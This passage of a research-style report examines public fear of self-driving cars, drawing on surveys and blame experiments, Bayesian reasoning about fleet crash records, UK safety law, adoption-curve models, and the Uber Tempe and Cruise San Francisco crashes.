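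Fear may have eased since then, but the evidence is weak. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that the 2024 survey included 1,010 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.1 points. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports 888 drivers and a margin of 4.4 points for the 2025 survey. Fear fell five points between the two surveys, which is less than their combined margin of about six. AAA does not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

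### A steadier measure

The AAA Foundation's survey tracks opinion over time better because its definitions stayed the same. Each year from 2019 to 2025, about 2,000 drivers watched a video explaining the levels of automation and then answered questions about each level. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports that trust in driver assistance that both steers and controls speed rose over the period, while trust in fully self-driving cars to avoid a crash and comfort with robotaxis both fell.

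Comfort with self-driving trains and subways rose over the same years, so people were turning against self-driving cars and buses in particular, not automation in general. Crash news is a plausible cause. The Foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns may have shaped opinion. But it did not ask people what news they had seen, and disputes over jobs or blocked streets could also explain why opinion worsened for road vehicles and not for trains.

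The trend fits the stronger claim better than most evidence does, because perceived danger seems to have risen while driverless cars built up a good safety record. But it doesn't show that fear rose *because* crashes became rarer, and Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers was already large several years ago. The comfort questions also described a car that can drive itself anywhere at any time, which no company offers, so some people may have become more doubtful about such a car without thinking worse of the robotaxis in Phoenix.

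In the same research, the Foundation happened to survey a small group of 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Both times, they said which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. At first, 107 of them (34%) chose one of the two highest levels, at which the car needs no human driver. By the second survey, 54 of those had switched to a lower level and 27 others had moved up to one of the top two, leaving 80 (25%).

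The same people answered both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change. Some movement toward the middle is expected, because somebody who starts at the top level can only move down, but that alone wouldn't normally make twice as many people leave the top two levels as join them. However, the Foundation warns that this group may not represent the country, and its much larger yearly samples showed no significant trend in preference for those levels. The switchers may also have learned to like driver assistance in their own cars, in which case crash news would explain little of the change.

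YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a different kind of question. In its May survey of 1,112 Americans, 38% thought driverless cars were safer than five years earlier and 22% thought they were less safe. The second group should be larger if the stronger claim described most people. People don't reliably remember what they believed five years ago, so the Foundation's repeated questions are better evidence of change. Still, many people seem to have noticed some improvement.

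When YouGov asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. When the human driver was the respondent instead, the share choosing the human-driven car rose only to 72%. The better-than-average effect can explain little of this answer, since most people consider even an average driver safer than a driverless car.

### Designs that could isolate the news

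An experiment could separate the effect of crash news from that of other changes over a year. Researchers would give a randomly chosen half of their participants a crash story, give the other half an unrelated story, and ask both groups the same questions. Any difference in their answers beyond chance would be due to the story. But the participants would have just read a story that researchers gave them, so researchers would need to question them again weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. They would also need to test a version of the story that included the crash rate, to see whether people adjusted their fear when they knew it.

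Penmetsa and colleagues (2021) compared Twitter posts from before and after crashes and found that the tone became more negative. Because posts are dated, researchers can check whether the change came hours or months after the news, which they can't do with yearly surveys. But people who post about a crash are not a representative sample of the public. A crash also gives existing critics a reason to post, so the average post can become more negative even if nobody has changed their mind.

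### What riding changes

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, 7% of whom had taken a ride. Among riders, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

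People who already felt comfortable with self-driving cars were more likely to choose to ride in one, so riders' greater comfort doesn't show that a ride reassures people. Riders also differ from other Americans in education and age, both of which are associated with comfort. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The figures were 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for those aged 65 or over.

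Self-selection could produce the whole 51-point gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. About 25% of all adults said they would be comfortable riding alone, and the survey's figures imply that roughly 20% of them had ridden, compared with about 2.6% of other adults. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were already comfortable would have to be about eight times as likely to have taken a ride. That is plausible, since people pay for rides and can easily avoid them. The true effect of riding is probably between zero and 51 points, and these surveys can't narrow that range.

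A better study would survey the same people before and after their first ride. Even then, people who volunteered for a ride would be more open to persuasion than people who refused. Researchers could reduce that problem by offering free rides to a random selection of residents and comparing everyone who was offered a ride, including those who declined, with residents who weren't offered one.

Comparing cities avoids some of the difficulty because residents don't decide whether Waymo operates in their city. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in cities where Waymo operates are more accepting, while most people elsewhere remain sceptical. But Waymo chooses its cities and has good reason to start in places that welcome new technology. Surveys in the same city before and after robotaxis arrive would be more convincing.

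Even if riding is very persuasive, too few people have done it to change national opinion much. If riding caused the whole 51-point gap, the 7% who have ridden would have raised the national share of comfortable people by less than four points. News about robotaxis reaches many more people. In the same survey, 81% knew that companies were offering driverless rides.

Riding in a driverless car may make people less afraid without making them content to leave decisions to the companies. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, and to say they would be more willing to cross the street in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one. But they were just as likely as non-riders to want a way to take manual control and to want communities to have a say, each of which three-quarters of all respondents wanted.

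### The gap between opinion and use

Attitudes toward robotaxis are a poor guide to how many people use them. In Pew's survey, 71% of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, but 23% were at least somewhat comfortable, more than four times the share who had ever ridden in one. The industry therefore still has many willing customers to reach.

A lack of service explains much of this. In YouGov's May survey, only 19% of people thought driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and about one in six of those had taken one. Another 32% of the whole sample said they definitely or probably would ride given the chance. That figure may overstate future use, because people often don't do what they tell pollsters they would. But some of the 55% who said they wouldn't ride may change their minds when a robotaxi is the quickest way home.

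The service is available in Los Angeles. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May. In it, 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. In the previous year, 5% had used a driverless car, and 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft.

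More residents considered driverless cars safe from harassment or crime (about 23%) than said the same of rides with a human driver (17%), and the difference was larger among women (21% against 13%). Someone who worries more about being alone with a stranger than about crashes may reasonably choose the robotaxi. Women were still less likely to have ridden in one in the national survey by Batur and Pendyala (4.1%, against 10.2% of men).

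YouGov's continuous brand tracking gives the clearest sign that opinion and use can move in different directions. In October 2026, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined during the year while their willingness to consider using it had grown faster. Both can happen at once because the two measures can depend on different people.

Opinion of a self-driving car company can worsen even as more people consider riding with it. Suppose 30 people in 100 like Waymo, 20 dislike it and 10 would consider a ride. A year later, after the company has expanded and received more coverage, 32 like it, 34 dislike it and 16 would consider a ride. Net favorability has fallen from plus 10 to minus 2, but the number of potential customers has grown by 60%. Suppose also that most of the new critics previously had no opinion and would never have ridden. Crash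 news could then cause the decline in favorability without the company losing any passengers.

Purchase records are better evidence than stated intentions. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses electronic receipts from Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area to compare 268 established Uber customers who took up Waymo with 9,493 who never rode with it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, total trips rose by 11% among those who took up Waymo and fell among those who didn't. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, so Waymo rides seem to have mostly added to Uber trips rather than replaced them.

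KitKat's death and the San Francisco blackout both happened between those two periods, and neither stopped these people from riding. This is weak evidence about the effect of crash news, because the analysis defines the group by its use of Waymo. Anyone the news put off entirely would be in the other group, along with people who had never thought about Waymo. YipitData also describes the 268 as unusually heavy early users.

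No public study seems to have measured robotaxi rides in the days after a serious incident. The closest evidence on behaviour is from aviation, where Dutch passenger numbers were slightly lower in months with more crash coverage. A robotaxi study would need daily ride counts from the city where the incident happened and from similar cities where it didn't. It would also need data on waiting times, because if more people want rides than there are cars, demand can fall without changing the number of trips. Cruise's service closed down after its crash, so there is no later ride data to show whether customers would have stayed.

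### People who don't choose the risk

Passengers can decide whether to accept the risk of a robotaxi, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can't. They seem about as uneasy as passengers would be. In YouGov's May survey, 61% of people said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, 62% as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars and 58% as a driver in such a city. With human drivers, the figures were 12%, 26% and 21%. Similarly, 63% of adults told AAA in 2018 that they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

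When YouGov asked which was safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61% of respondents chose the human-driven car and 11% chose the driverless one. Fear of giving up control can't fully explain this preference, since a pedestrian has no control over a human driver either. The preference also doesn't match the safety record, as Waymo reports its largest improvements in some of the crashes that pedestrians worry about.

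People who never intend to ride in driverless cars can still influence regulation by voting. YouGov found that 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their city or town and 31% supported it. It also found that 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars, while 6% wanted less. Among people aged 65 or over, who almost never ride in them, 73% wanted *much* more regulation, compared with 30% of those under 30.

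People can want self-driving cars regulated without wanting them banned. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Riders want community oversight as much as non-riders do, so demands for rules can't all be attributed to frightening headlines.

Much of the opposition to self-driving cars comes from worry about jobs rather than accidents. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of people chose job losses, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. More people expected driverless cars to harm the job market (43%) than road safety (32%). YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis,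 2026) reports that Britons feared job losses most. A better crash record would not ease that worry, and might add to it by helping robotaxis spread faster.

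## Whether machine errors are judged more harshly, and whether they should be

Most people want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver before they will ride in one. This seems to be partly because they distrust machines and partly because they overrate their own driving. After a crash, they usually blame a driverless car more than they would blame a person for the same mistake. But when a human and a machine share the driving and both fail, they tend to blame the human more. Some reasons for being stricter with machines are sound, although one of the best gets weaker as a fleet drives more miles.

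### How safe people say the car must be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 people in total and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In the first, they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer, meaning one that would avoid 10% of the accidents that average drivers have.

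The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated themselves higher demanded a safer car. That makes sense if they are right about their own driving, because someone who avoids two thirds of accidents would be worse off in a car that avoids only half.

A median of 66% doesn't prove that people overrate themselves. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 21, for a total of 30. If everyone drove like the nine, there would be only 10 crashes, so nine out of ten drivers could truthfully claim that two thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. The answer scale also didn't let anyone rate themselves below average.

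The second study avoided both problems by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they thought they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, which is too high because half of all drivers can't be in the top quarter. According to Bonnefon, 5% answered 100%, which would mean they were safer than every other driver in the country. This is strong evidence of the better-than-average effect.

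### Separating self-regard from distrust of machines

In all three studies, a random half of the participants answered the safety question about a human driver instead of a self-driving car, so both groups should overrate their own driving to the same degree. If people demand a high level of safety only because they think they drive well, they should demand the same level from a human stranger. Any extra safety they demand of the car is due to *algorithm aversion*, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

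On average, participants in the third study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. The 11-point gap measures algorithm aversion. But 68% is 18 points above the midpoint of 50%, so participants would have demanded most of the car's extra safety from anyone who drove them.

The second study's regression results suggest that algorithm aversion matters most among people who rate their own driving less highly. For a driver safer than 75% of Americans, the odds of accepting a human were about three times the odds of accepting a machine among people who rated themselves below that level. The odds were nearly equal among people who rated themselves above it, perhaps because they considered both drivers worse than themselves.

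Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting people's self-ratings would make them less demanding. In May 2018, they told half of the 1,925 participants in the third study about the better-than-average effect and gave examples, including driving. That half placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, and the other half at the 73rd. The informed participants also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars showed no detectable change.

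This result poses a problem for Slotkin's view that the double standard comes partly from people overrating their own driving. If overrating themselves made people demand more of machines, correcting it should have reduced those demands. People who have just read about overconfidence may rate themselves more modestly without believing it. But they also became more lenient toward human drivers, so the correction affected more than their self-ratings.

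All of these answers were about hypothetical cars. Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is a bigger advantage than the median participant in the first study claimed to have over the average driver. Yet most people in YouGov's 2026 survey thought they would be safer with an average person driving. So a high standard can't be the only obstacle. Many people must either not know about Waymo's record or not believe it.

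### Five times as safe

*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, measured how safe people require each kind of car to be. Interviewers in South Korea and China approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls and asked how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Each person answered about either human-driven or self-driving cars, so no one was asked to compare the two. Fewer people accepted the more frequent risks, so the researchers could estimate the risk that a given share of each group would accept and compare the groups.

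In South Korea, the acceptable risk of death was 5.5 times as high for human-driven cars as for self-driving cars, and in China it was 4.7 times as high. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Liu and colleagues conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

Those answers may reflect what people wish for more than what they would tolerate. South Korea's actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half of the South Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the equivalent figure, yet people in both countries still use the roads. The samples were also unrepresentative, and most people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

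A follow-up with South Korean students tested the fivefold figure. Students rated their willingness to ride in a taxi of average safety at 6.1 out of 10 if a human drove it and 4.6 if it drove itself. A separate group of 120 students rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe at 5.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human driver's score. The researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so a smaller improvement might have been enough. The safer taxi still caused more fear than the human driver (5.4 against 3.5), which suggests that people may become willing to ride before they stop being afraid.

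If people react to each crash by a self-driving car as they would to five crashes by human drivers, a tenfold fall in crashes still reduces perceived danger tenfold. A constant demand for extra safety therefore supports neither the weaker nor the stronger claim about fear. The weaker claim would follow only if people became stricter as the cars improved, and none of these studies followed the same people over time.

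### Who gets the blame after a crash

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most of the stories, one driver controlled the car and a second was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be human or machine.

In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course, and the second took over and steered into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver, and the researchers found no reliable difference in blame between humans and machines. In other stories, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. People blamed the human more than the machine in these cases, whether the human was the first driver or the second.

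That difference varied widely. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in two studies of online workers, 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human got more blame in each of these studies, but a difference of less than 3 points may not matter much in practice.

These findings apply to driver assistance and not to robotaxis, which have no supervisor at the wheel to take some of the blame. People rated the blame due to the car or its maker at 76 when a fully automated car made the same mistake alone, compared with 60 when a human supervisor had also failed to act.

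*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a similar pattern. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore go too easy on carmakers, who would then have less reason to improve their designs. In advice described by Quartz, psychologists had warned that juries would instead impose ruinous liability. Both could be right if juries excuse the makers of driver-assistance systems and punish the operators of driverless cars.

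Blaming the human doesn't seem to protect the technology's reputation. According to Awad and colleagues, the press focused on the distracted test operator after the 2018 Uber crash. Polls still found that more Americans had become afraid of self-driving cars.

In other experiments, people judged machines more harshly than humans. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes a study by Peng Liu and colleagues in which either the human or the automation caused a partly automated car to crash. When the automation was the cause, participants judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victim should get more compensation. This was true of both injuries and deaths.

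The wording may explain some of that difference. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that in these stories the machine's error was a "malfunction" and the human's was "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, while everyone is inattentive sometimes.

Zhang and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain the same six traffic incidents, each in three versions that ranged from a near miss to a crash with injuries. They told half of the participants that an advanced computer system was driving, and the other half that an experienced person was. In five of the six incidents, people blamed the computer more and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human much more. A second experiment linked this reversal to how easily a human driver could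 have foreseen the accident.

People therefore seem to blame drivers most for failing at something they expect that kind of driver to do well. If so, as the cars improve and people come to believe that they almost never miss a hazard, people may judge each miss more harshly. Perceived danger would then fall by less than real danger, consistent with the weaker claim, even if news coverage stayed the same. This is a guess based on a single set of experiments, and testing it would require repeating them as the cars become familiar.

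People may also judge humans and machines equally harshly when both act independently in the same event. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, people placed more blame on whoever had violated a norm, and the increase was similar for humans and machines. People can apparently judge a doctor and a medical AI by the same standard after something has gone wrong, but they might still want the AI to make fewer errors than the doctor before they would use it. Shariff and colleagues cite earlier research on medical diagnosis in which people resisted algorithms that performed at least as well as humans.

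Passengers may get some of the blame too. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held users of driverless cars, including driverless taxis, responsible for accidents because they expected users to foresee what might happen, not because users seemed to have control. Some people may therefore avoid driverless taxis for fear of being responsible for hurting someone else, even if they aren't worried about their own safety.

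### What one crash reveals about a fleet

A strong reaction to a machine's crash can be reasonable if the crash is a sign that others will follow. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the social impact of an accident depends partly on its signal value, or what it suggests about future accidents. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because the public understands trains and expects an occasional wreck, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

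Robotaxi crashes can have high signal value because a software fault in one car may be in all of them. Suppose such a fault causes one death per 50 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would kill someone about every 50 days, and a fleet ten times as large about every five days.

How much people should worry after one death depends on how far the fleet has driven. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new fleet is dangerous and kills 2 people per 100 million miles, which is worse than human drivers, and an 80% chance that it is safe and kills only 0.2.

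Over 50 million miles, the dangerous fleet would cause one death on average and the safe fleet 0.1. By the Poisson formula, the chance of exactly one death is about 37% for the dangerous fleet and 9% for the safe one, so one death is about four times as likely if the fleet is dangerous. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by four, the observer should now think there is about a 50% chance that the fleet is dangerous.

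If the fleet has instead driven 500 million miles with one death, the observer should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 0.03%. A dangerous fleet would be expected to kill about ten people over that distance, and its chance of killing exactly one is about 0.05%. For a safe fleet, that chance is 37%.

In general, after *k* deaths in *m* hundred million miles,

odds that the fleet is dangerous = 0.25 × 10^*k* × e^(−1.8*m*)

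Each death multiplies the odds by ten, and every 100 million miles divides them by about six.

| Miles driven | Chance the fleet is dangerous, after no deaths | Chance the fleet is dangerous, after one death |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 9% | 50% |
| 128 million | 2.4% | 20% |
| 250 million | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 500 million | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A death at any mileage raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the fleet is the dangerous one. One death in less than about 128 million miles leaves the observer more worried than at the start. Over a longer distance, such as 500 million miles, the observer ends up less worried because the fleet has driven so far with only one death.

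Who was responsible for a death can matter as much as mileage. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after 271.3 million miles. In this example, the chance that the fleet is dangerous falls from the original 20% to about 0.2% if neither crash counts as a death caused by the fleet, but only to about 16% if both do. Real fleets could have many death rates other than these two, and their rates can change. After a major software update, the old miles may be less relevant, so a crash soon afterwards could deserve nearly as much concern as one in a fleet's first year.

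This reasoning doesn't require a stricter standard for machines. The observer could accept the same death rate from humans and machines and still react more strongly to a robotaxi crash, because it is stronger evidence about future crashes. That is a good reason to investigate an early death thoroughly and perhaps to pause the service, but not to demand forever that the cars be five times as safe as human drivers.

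### Reasons that don't fade with mileage

Other arguments for strictness would still apply to a fleet with a long record. One is that pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to the risk. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people find a risk less acceptable when it is new or outside their control. But lack of consent is a strong objection only if driverless cars increase the risk to somebody, because pedestrians didn't agree to share the road with human drivers either, and keeping a safer car off the road leaves them with the more dangerous one.

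The people most exposed to drivers' mistakes may be more accepting of self-driving cars. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. The same paper criticises researchers for usually asking how risky people find automated cars and seldom asking how risky they find the human drivers around them. Without the second question, researchers can mistake a fear of cars in general for a fear of automated ones.

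Another argument for judging machine errors more harshly is accountability. A human driver who kills someone may go to prison, and may also die in the crash, while software can't be punished or killed. Yet a company can pay compensation, and a regulator can take its whole fleet off the road, which may prevent more deaths than punishing one driver would. Accountability therefore requires a clearly liable company, honest disclosure and compensation for victims, but not a lower death rate. A stricter limit on deaths might make sense where regulators have to rely on a company's own account of its crashes, but independent access to the data would solve that problem more directly.

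Some of the anger at machines may come from feeling betrayed. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people wanted larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If the harm is about as bad as the disease, that choice nearly doubles the chance of a bad outcome. Rejecting a much safer car because it occasionally kills someone would be a similar mistake. Companies that advertise their cars mainly as life-savers make this reaction more likely.

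The best reason to hold self-driving cars to a stricter rule permanently is how they could distribute harm. Bonnefon gives the example of a car overtaking a cyclist. If it leaves less space, the cyclist's risk rises slightly and the passengers' risk falls. One driver could do this for life without hurting anyone, but a large fleet that always did it would injure more cyclists. The European Union has already banned bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some cars, for shifting risk in this way. They protected passengers slightly but killed an estimated two or three extra pedestrians a year in Britain.

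Such a rule would have to specify a fair distribution of harm. Bonnefon points out that today's pattern of deaths has no special moral authority, as it results from human reflexes and the design of roads. Requiring driverless cars to reproduce it could prevent improvements that help everyone but some groups more than others. A better rule would require that no group ends up in more danger than it is now. A fleet could then halve deaths among passengers and cut them by only a tenth among cyclists, but it couldn't make cyclists less safe to protect passengers.

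### The standard in law

British law sets a safety standard for driverless cars that is higher than the average driver's but short of perfection. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and making British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

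The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The law therefore holds people and machines to the same standard on paper, but it will probably be stricter with machines in practice, because a vehicle must be shown to meet the standard before it can drive itself on public roads, while many people go on driving when tired or distracted.

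In June 2026 the government published a draft of the principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain has too few driverless miles to test one and the results would arrive only after the cars were on the road. Officials would instead look at how a vehicle behaves, including how it anticipates hazards and treats vulnerable road users.

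The draft's ten principles address some of the arguments for strictness. Under them, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users, which would cover Bonnefon's cyclists. The principles also require any comparison with human drivers to use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This standard is harder to beat than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

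The main weakness of the "careful and competent" test is that nobody has defined it precisely. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test, which would require a car to drive as well as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British draft relies on general descriptions of good driving, so people could still argue after a crash about whether a careful person would have avoided it. Koopman expects members of the public to ask whether they would have avoided it themselves.

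The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) suggests that the public could accept a safety standard for driverless cars that is higher than the standard of an average driver. In workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, some expected the cars to "make no mistakes", and one group used a comparison with surgeons to argue that machines should exceed human standards. One participant thought that people are lenient with human drivers and should give machines the same chance. The share who considered the standard reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, and participants accepted it once they understood that it was above that of an average driver. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and people who had spent hours discussing the standard with experts may not react to a crash as other people would.

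The principles are not yet final. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027 (Department for Transport, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The full system of regulation is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence (Beyond the Vote, 2026). Passenger services can start sooner under a separate permit scheme. Lightwood's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced that the government had laid regulations for the scheme before Parliament on 23 April 2026. A draft United Nations regulation would also require safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful" human driver. In June 2026, the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

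## What this means for the speed of adoption

Fear of accidents can slow the adoption of driverless cars even if it doesn't deter passengers. After the best-known incidents so far, regulators and companies took cars off the road, but there is little sign that riders stayed away.

### How fear could slow an adoption curve

An *adoption curve* plots the share of potential users who have taken up a technology over time. It is usually S-shaped, because a new product spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again when few people are left to join. In 1969 Frank Bass published a simple formula for such curves, which companies still use to forecast sales. If *F* is the share of people who have adopted so far, the share who adopt in the next year is roughly

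(*a* + *bF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *a* is outside influence, such as advertising, and *b* is imitation, such as trying a robotaxi because a friend likes them. The last factor, 1 − *F*, is the share of people who haven't adopted yet. Imitation does nothing at launch, when there is nobody to imitate, but soon brings in most of the new users. Starting from no users, half of people will have adopted after

ln(2 + *b*/*a*) / (*a* + *b*) years

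The values here are illustrative and don't come from robotaxi data. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.4, the halfway point comes after ln(42)/0.41, or 9.1 years. If crash news makes people less willing to follow their friends and *b* falls to 0.3, the halfway point moves to 11.2 years. Cutting *a* by the same proportion instead, to 0.0075, would add only about nine months.

Fear could also affect adoption in other ways. A company might withdraw its cars for two years after a crash, then resume growing from where it stopped. Or 30% of people might always refuse to ride, while everyone else adopts the cars at the original pace.

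| Effect of fear | Half of people have adopted after | 90% have adopted after | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 years | 14.4 years | 100% |
| Imitation falls to 0.3 for good | 11.2 years | 18.2 years | 100% |
| Service stops for two years | 11.1 years | 16.4 years | 100% |
| 30% of people never ride | 11.3 years | never | 70% |

All three kinds of fear delay the halfway point by about two years, but they lead to different numbers of deaths. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and proportionally fewer with fewer users. The lasting fall in imitation would then lead to about 22,000 extra deaths in total, and the two-year stop to 20,000. The refusers would eventually add 3,000 deaths a year for as long as they refused.

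A temporary scare delays adoption much less than a lasting one. If imitation fell to 0.3 for only the first two years after launch, the halfway point would come about two months late. The same scare in the seventh and eighth years would delay it by five or six months, because by then most new users are imitators.

The two claims about fear have opposite implications for *b*. If the weaker claim is true, imitation should get stronger as the cars become safer, though by less than the safety record would justify. The stronger claim implies that imitation would weaken instead, so better engineering could slow adoption.

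We can't tell from early growth which is happening. About 7% of American adults had taken a driverless ride by early 2026. If one ride counts as adoption, the formula predicts that another 3.5% of adults will adopt in the next year if *b* is 0.4, or 2.9% if *b* is 0.3. Adding a few cities or a few thousand cars would easily hide that difference.

The formula also assumes that everyone who wants the product can get it, which isn't true of robotaxis. Suppose 100,000 people a day want a ride in a city where the fleet can carry 60,000. If a crash frightens off a fifth of them, 80,000 still want a ride, the cars stay full, and waits get shorter. If a regulator orders half the cars off the road, rides fall to 30,000 at once. While cars are scarce, fear can slow adoption much more by changing what regulators and companies do than by changing what riders want.

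### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the first in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. That alone would explain heavy coverage, and the details were also damaging. According to a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, the car's sensors had detected the woman six seconds before impact, and neither the software nor the human operator braked. Federal investigators said emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour.

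Emergency braking therefore depended entirely on the operator. Martyn Thomas, a specialist in safety-critical systems, told the magazine that relying on a bored human to take over at the crucial moment was "never going to succeed". In a 2017 simulator study at the University of Southampton, people took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control.

Uber suspended its road tests immediately after the crash, and Arizona's governor soon barred the company from testing in the state. Uber resumed testing elsewhere on a smaller scale that December and sold its self-driving division two years later, when it was also cutting costs. The crash badly damaged the programme, but it may not have been the only reason Uber sold it.

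Arizona acted only against Uber after the death. It let other companies continue, and Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020. The novelty of the death probably made some official response unavoidable, but it doesn't explain why officials singled out Uber. A general fear of self-driving cars doesn't explain it either, since that would have been a reason to stop Waymo too. Uber's decision to rely on an inattentive operator is a better explanation.

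### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Koopman lists five errors that the Cruise robotaxi made before it dragged the pedestrian. It accelerated toward her while she was in a crosswalk, on the assumption that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It detected a human-driven car hitting her in the next lane but did not react to the likely consequences. It then hit her at nearly full speed, although a computer could have reacted fast enough to stop. As far as Koopman can tell, neither the car nor its support team called the emergency services. The software then lost track of her, and after a brief stop the car moved off again with her underneath.

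Human drivers could have made several of these mistakes, and the driver in the next lane also failed to slow down for the woman. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the robotaxi moved off again because Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a collision, which was supposed to be safer. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the woman's legs were partly visible to one of the car's cameras. It adds that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making its cars wait for a remote worker's approval before moving again after hitting a pedestrian.

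Cruise then failed to volunteer that its car had dragged her. Its remote assistance staff seem to have known almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for themselves early the next morning. Investigators hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

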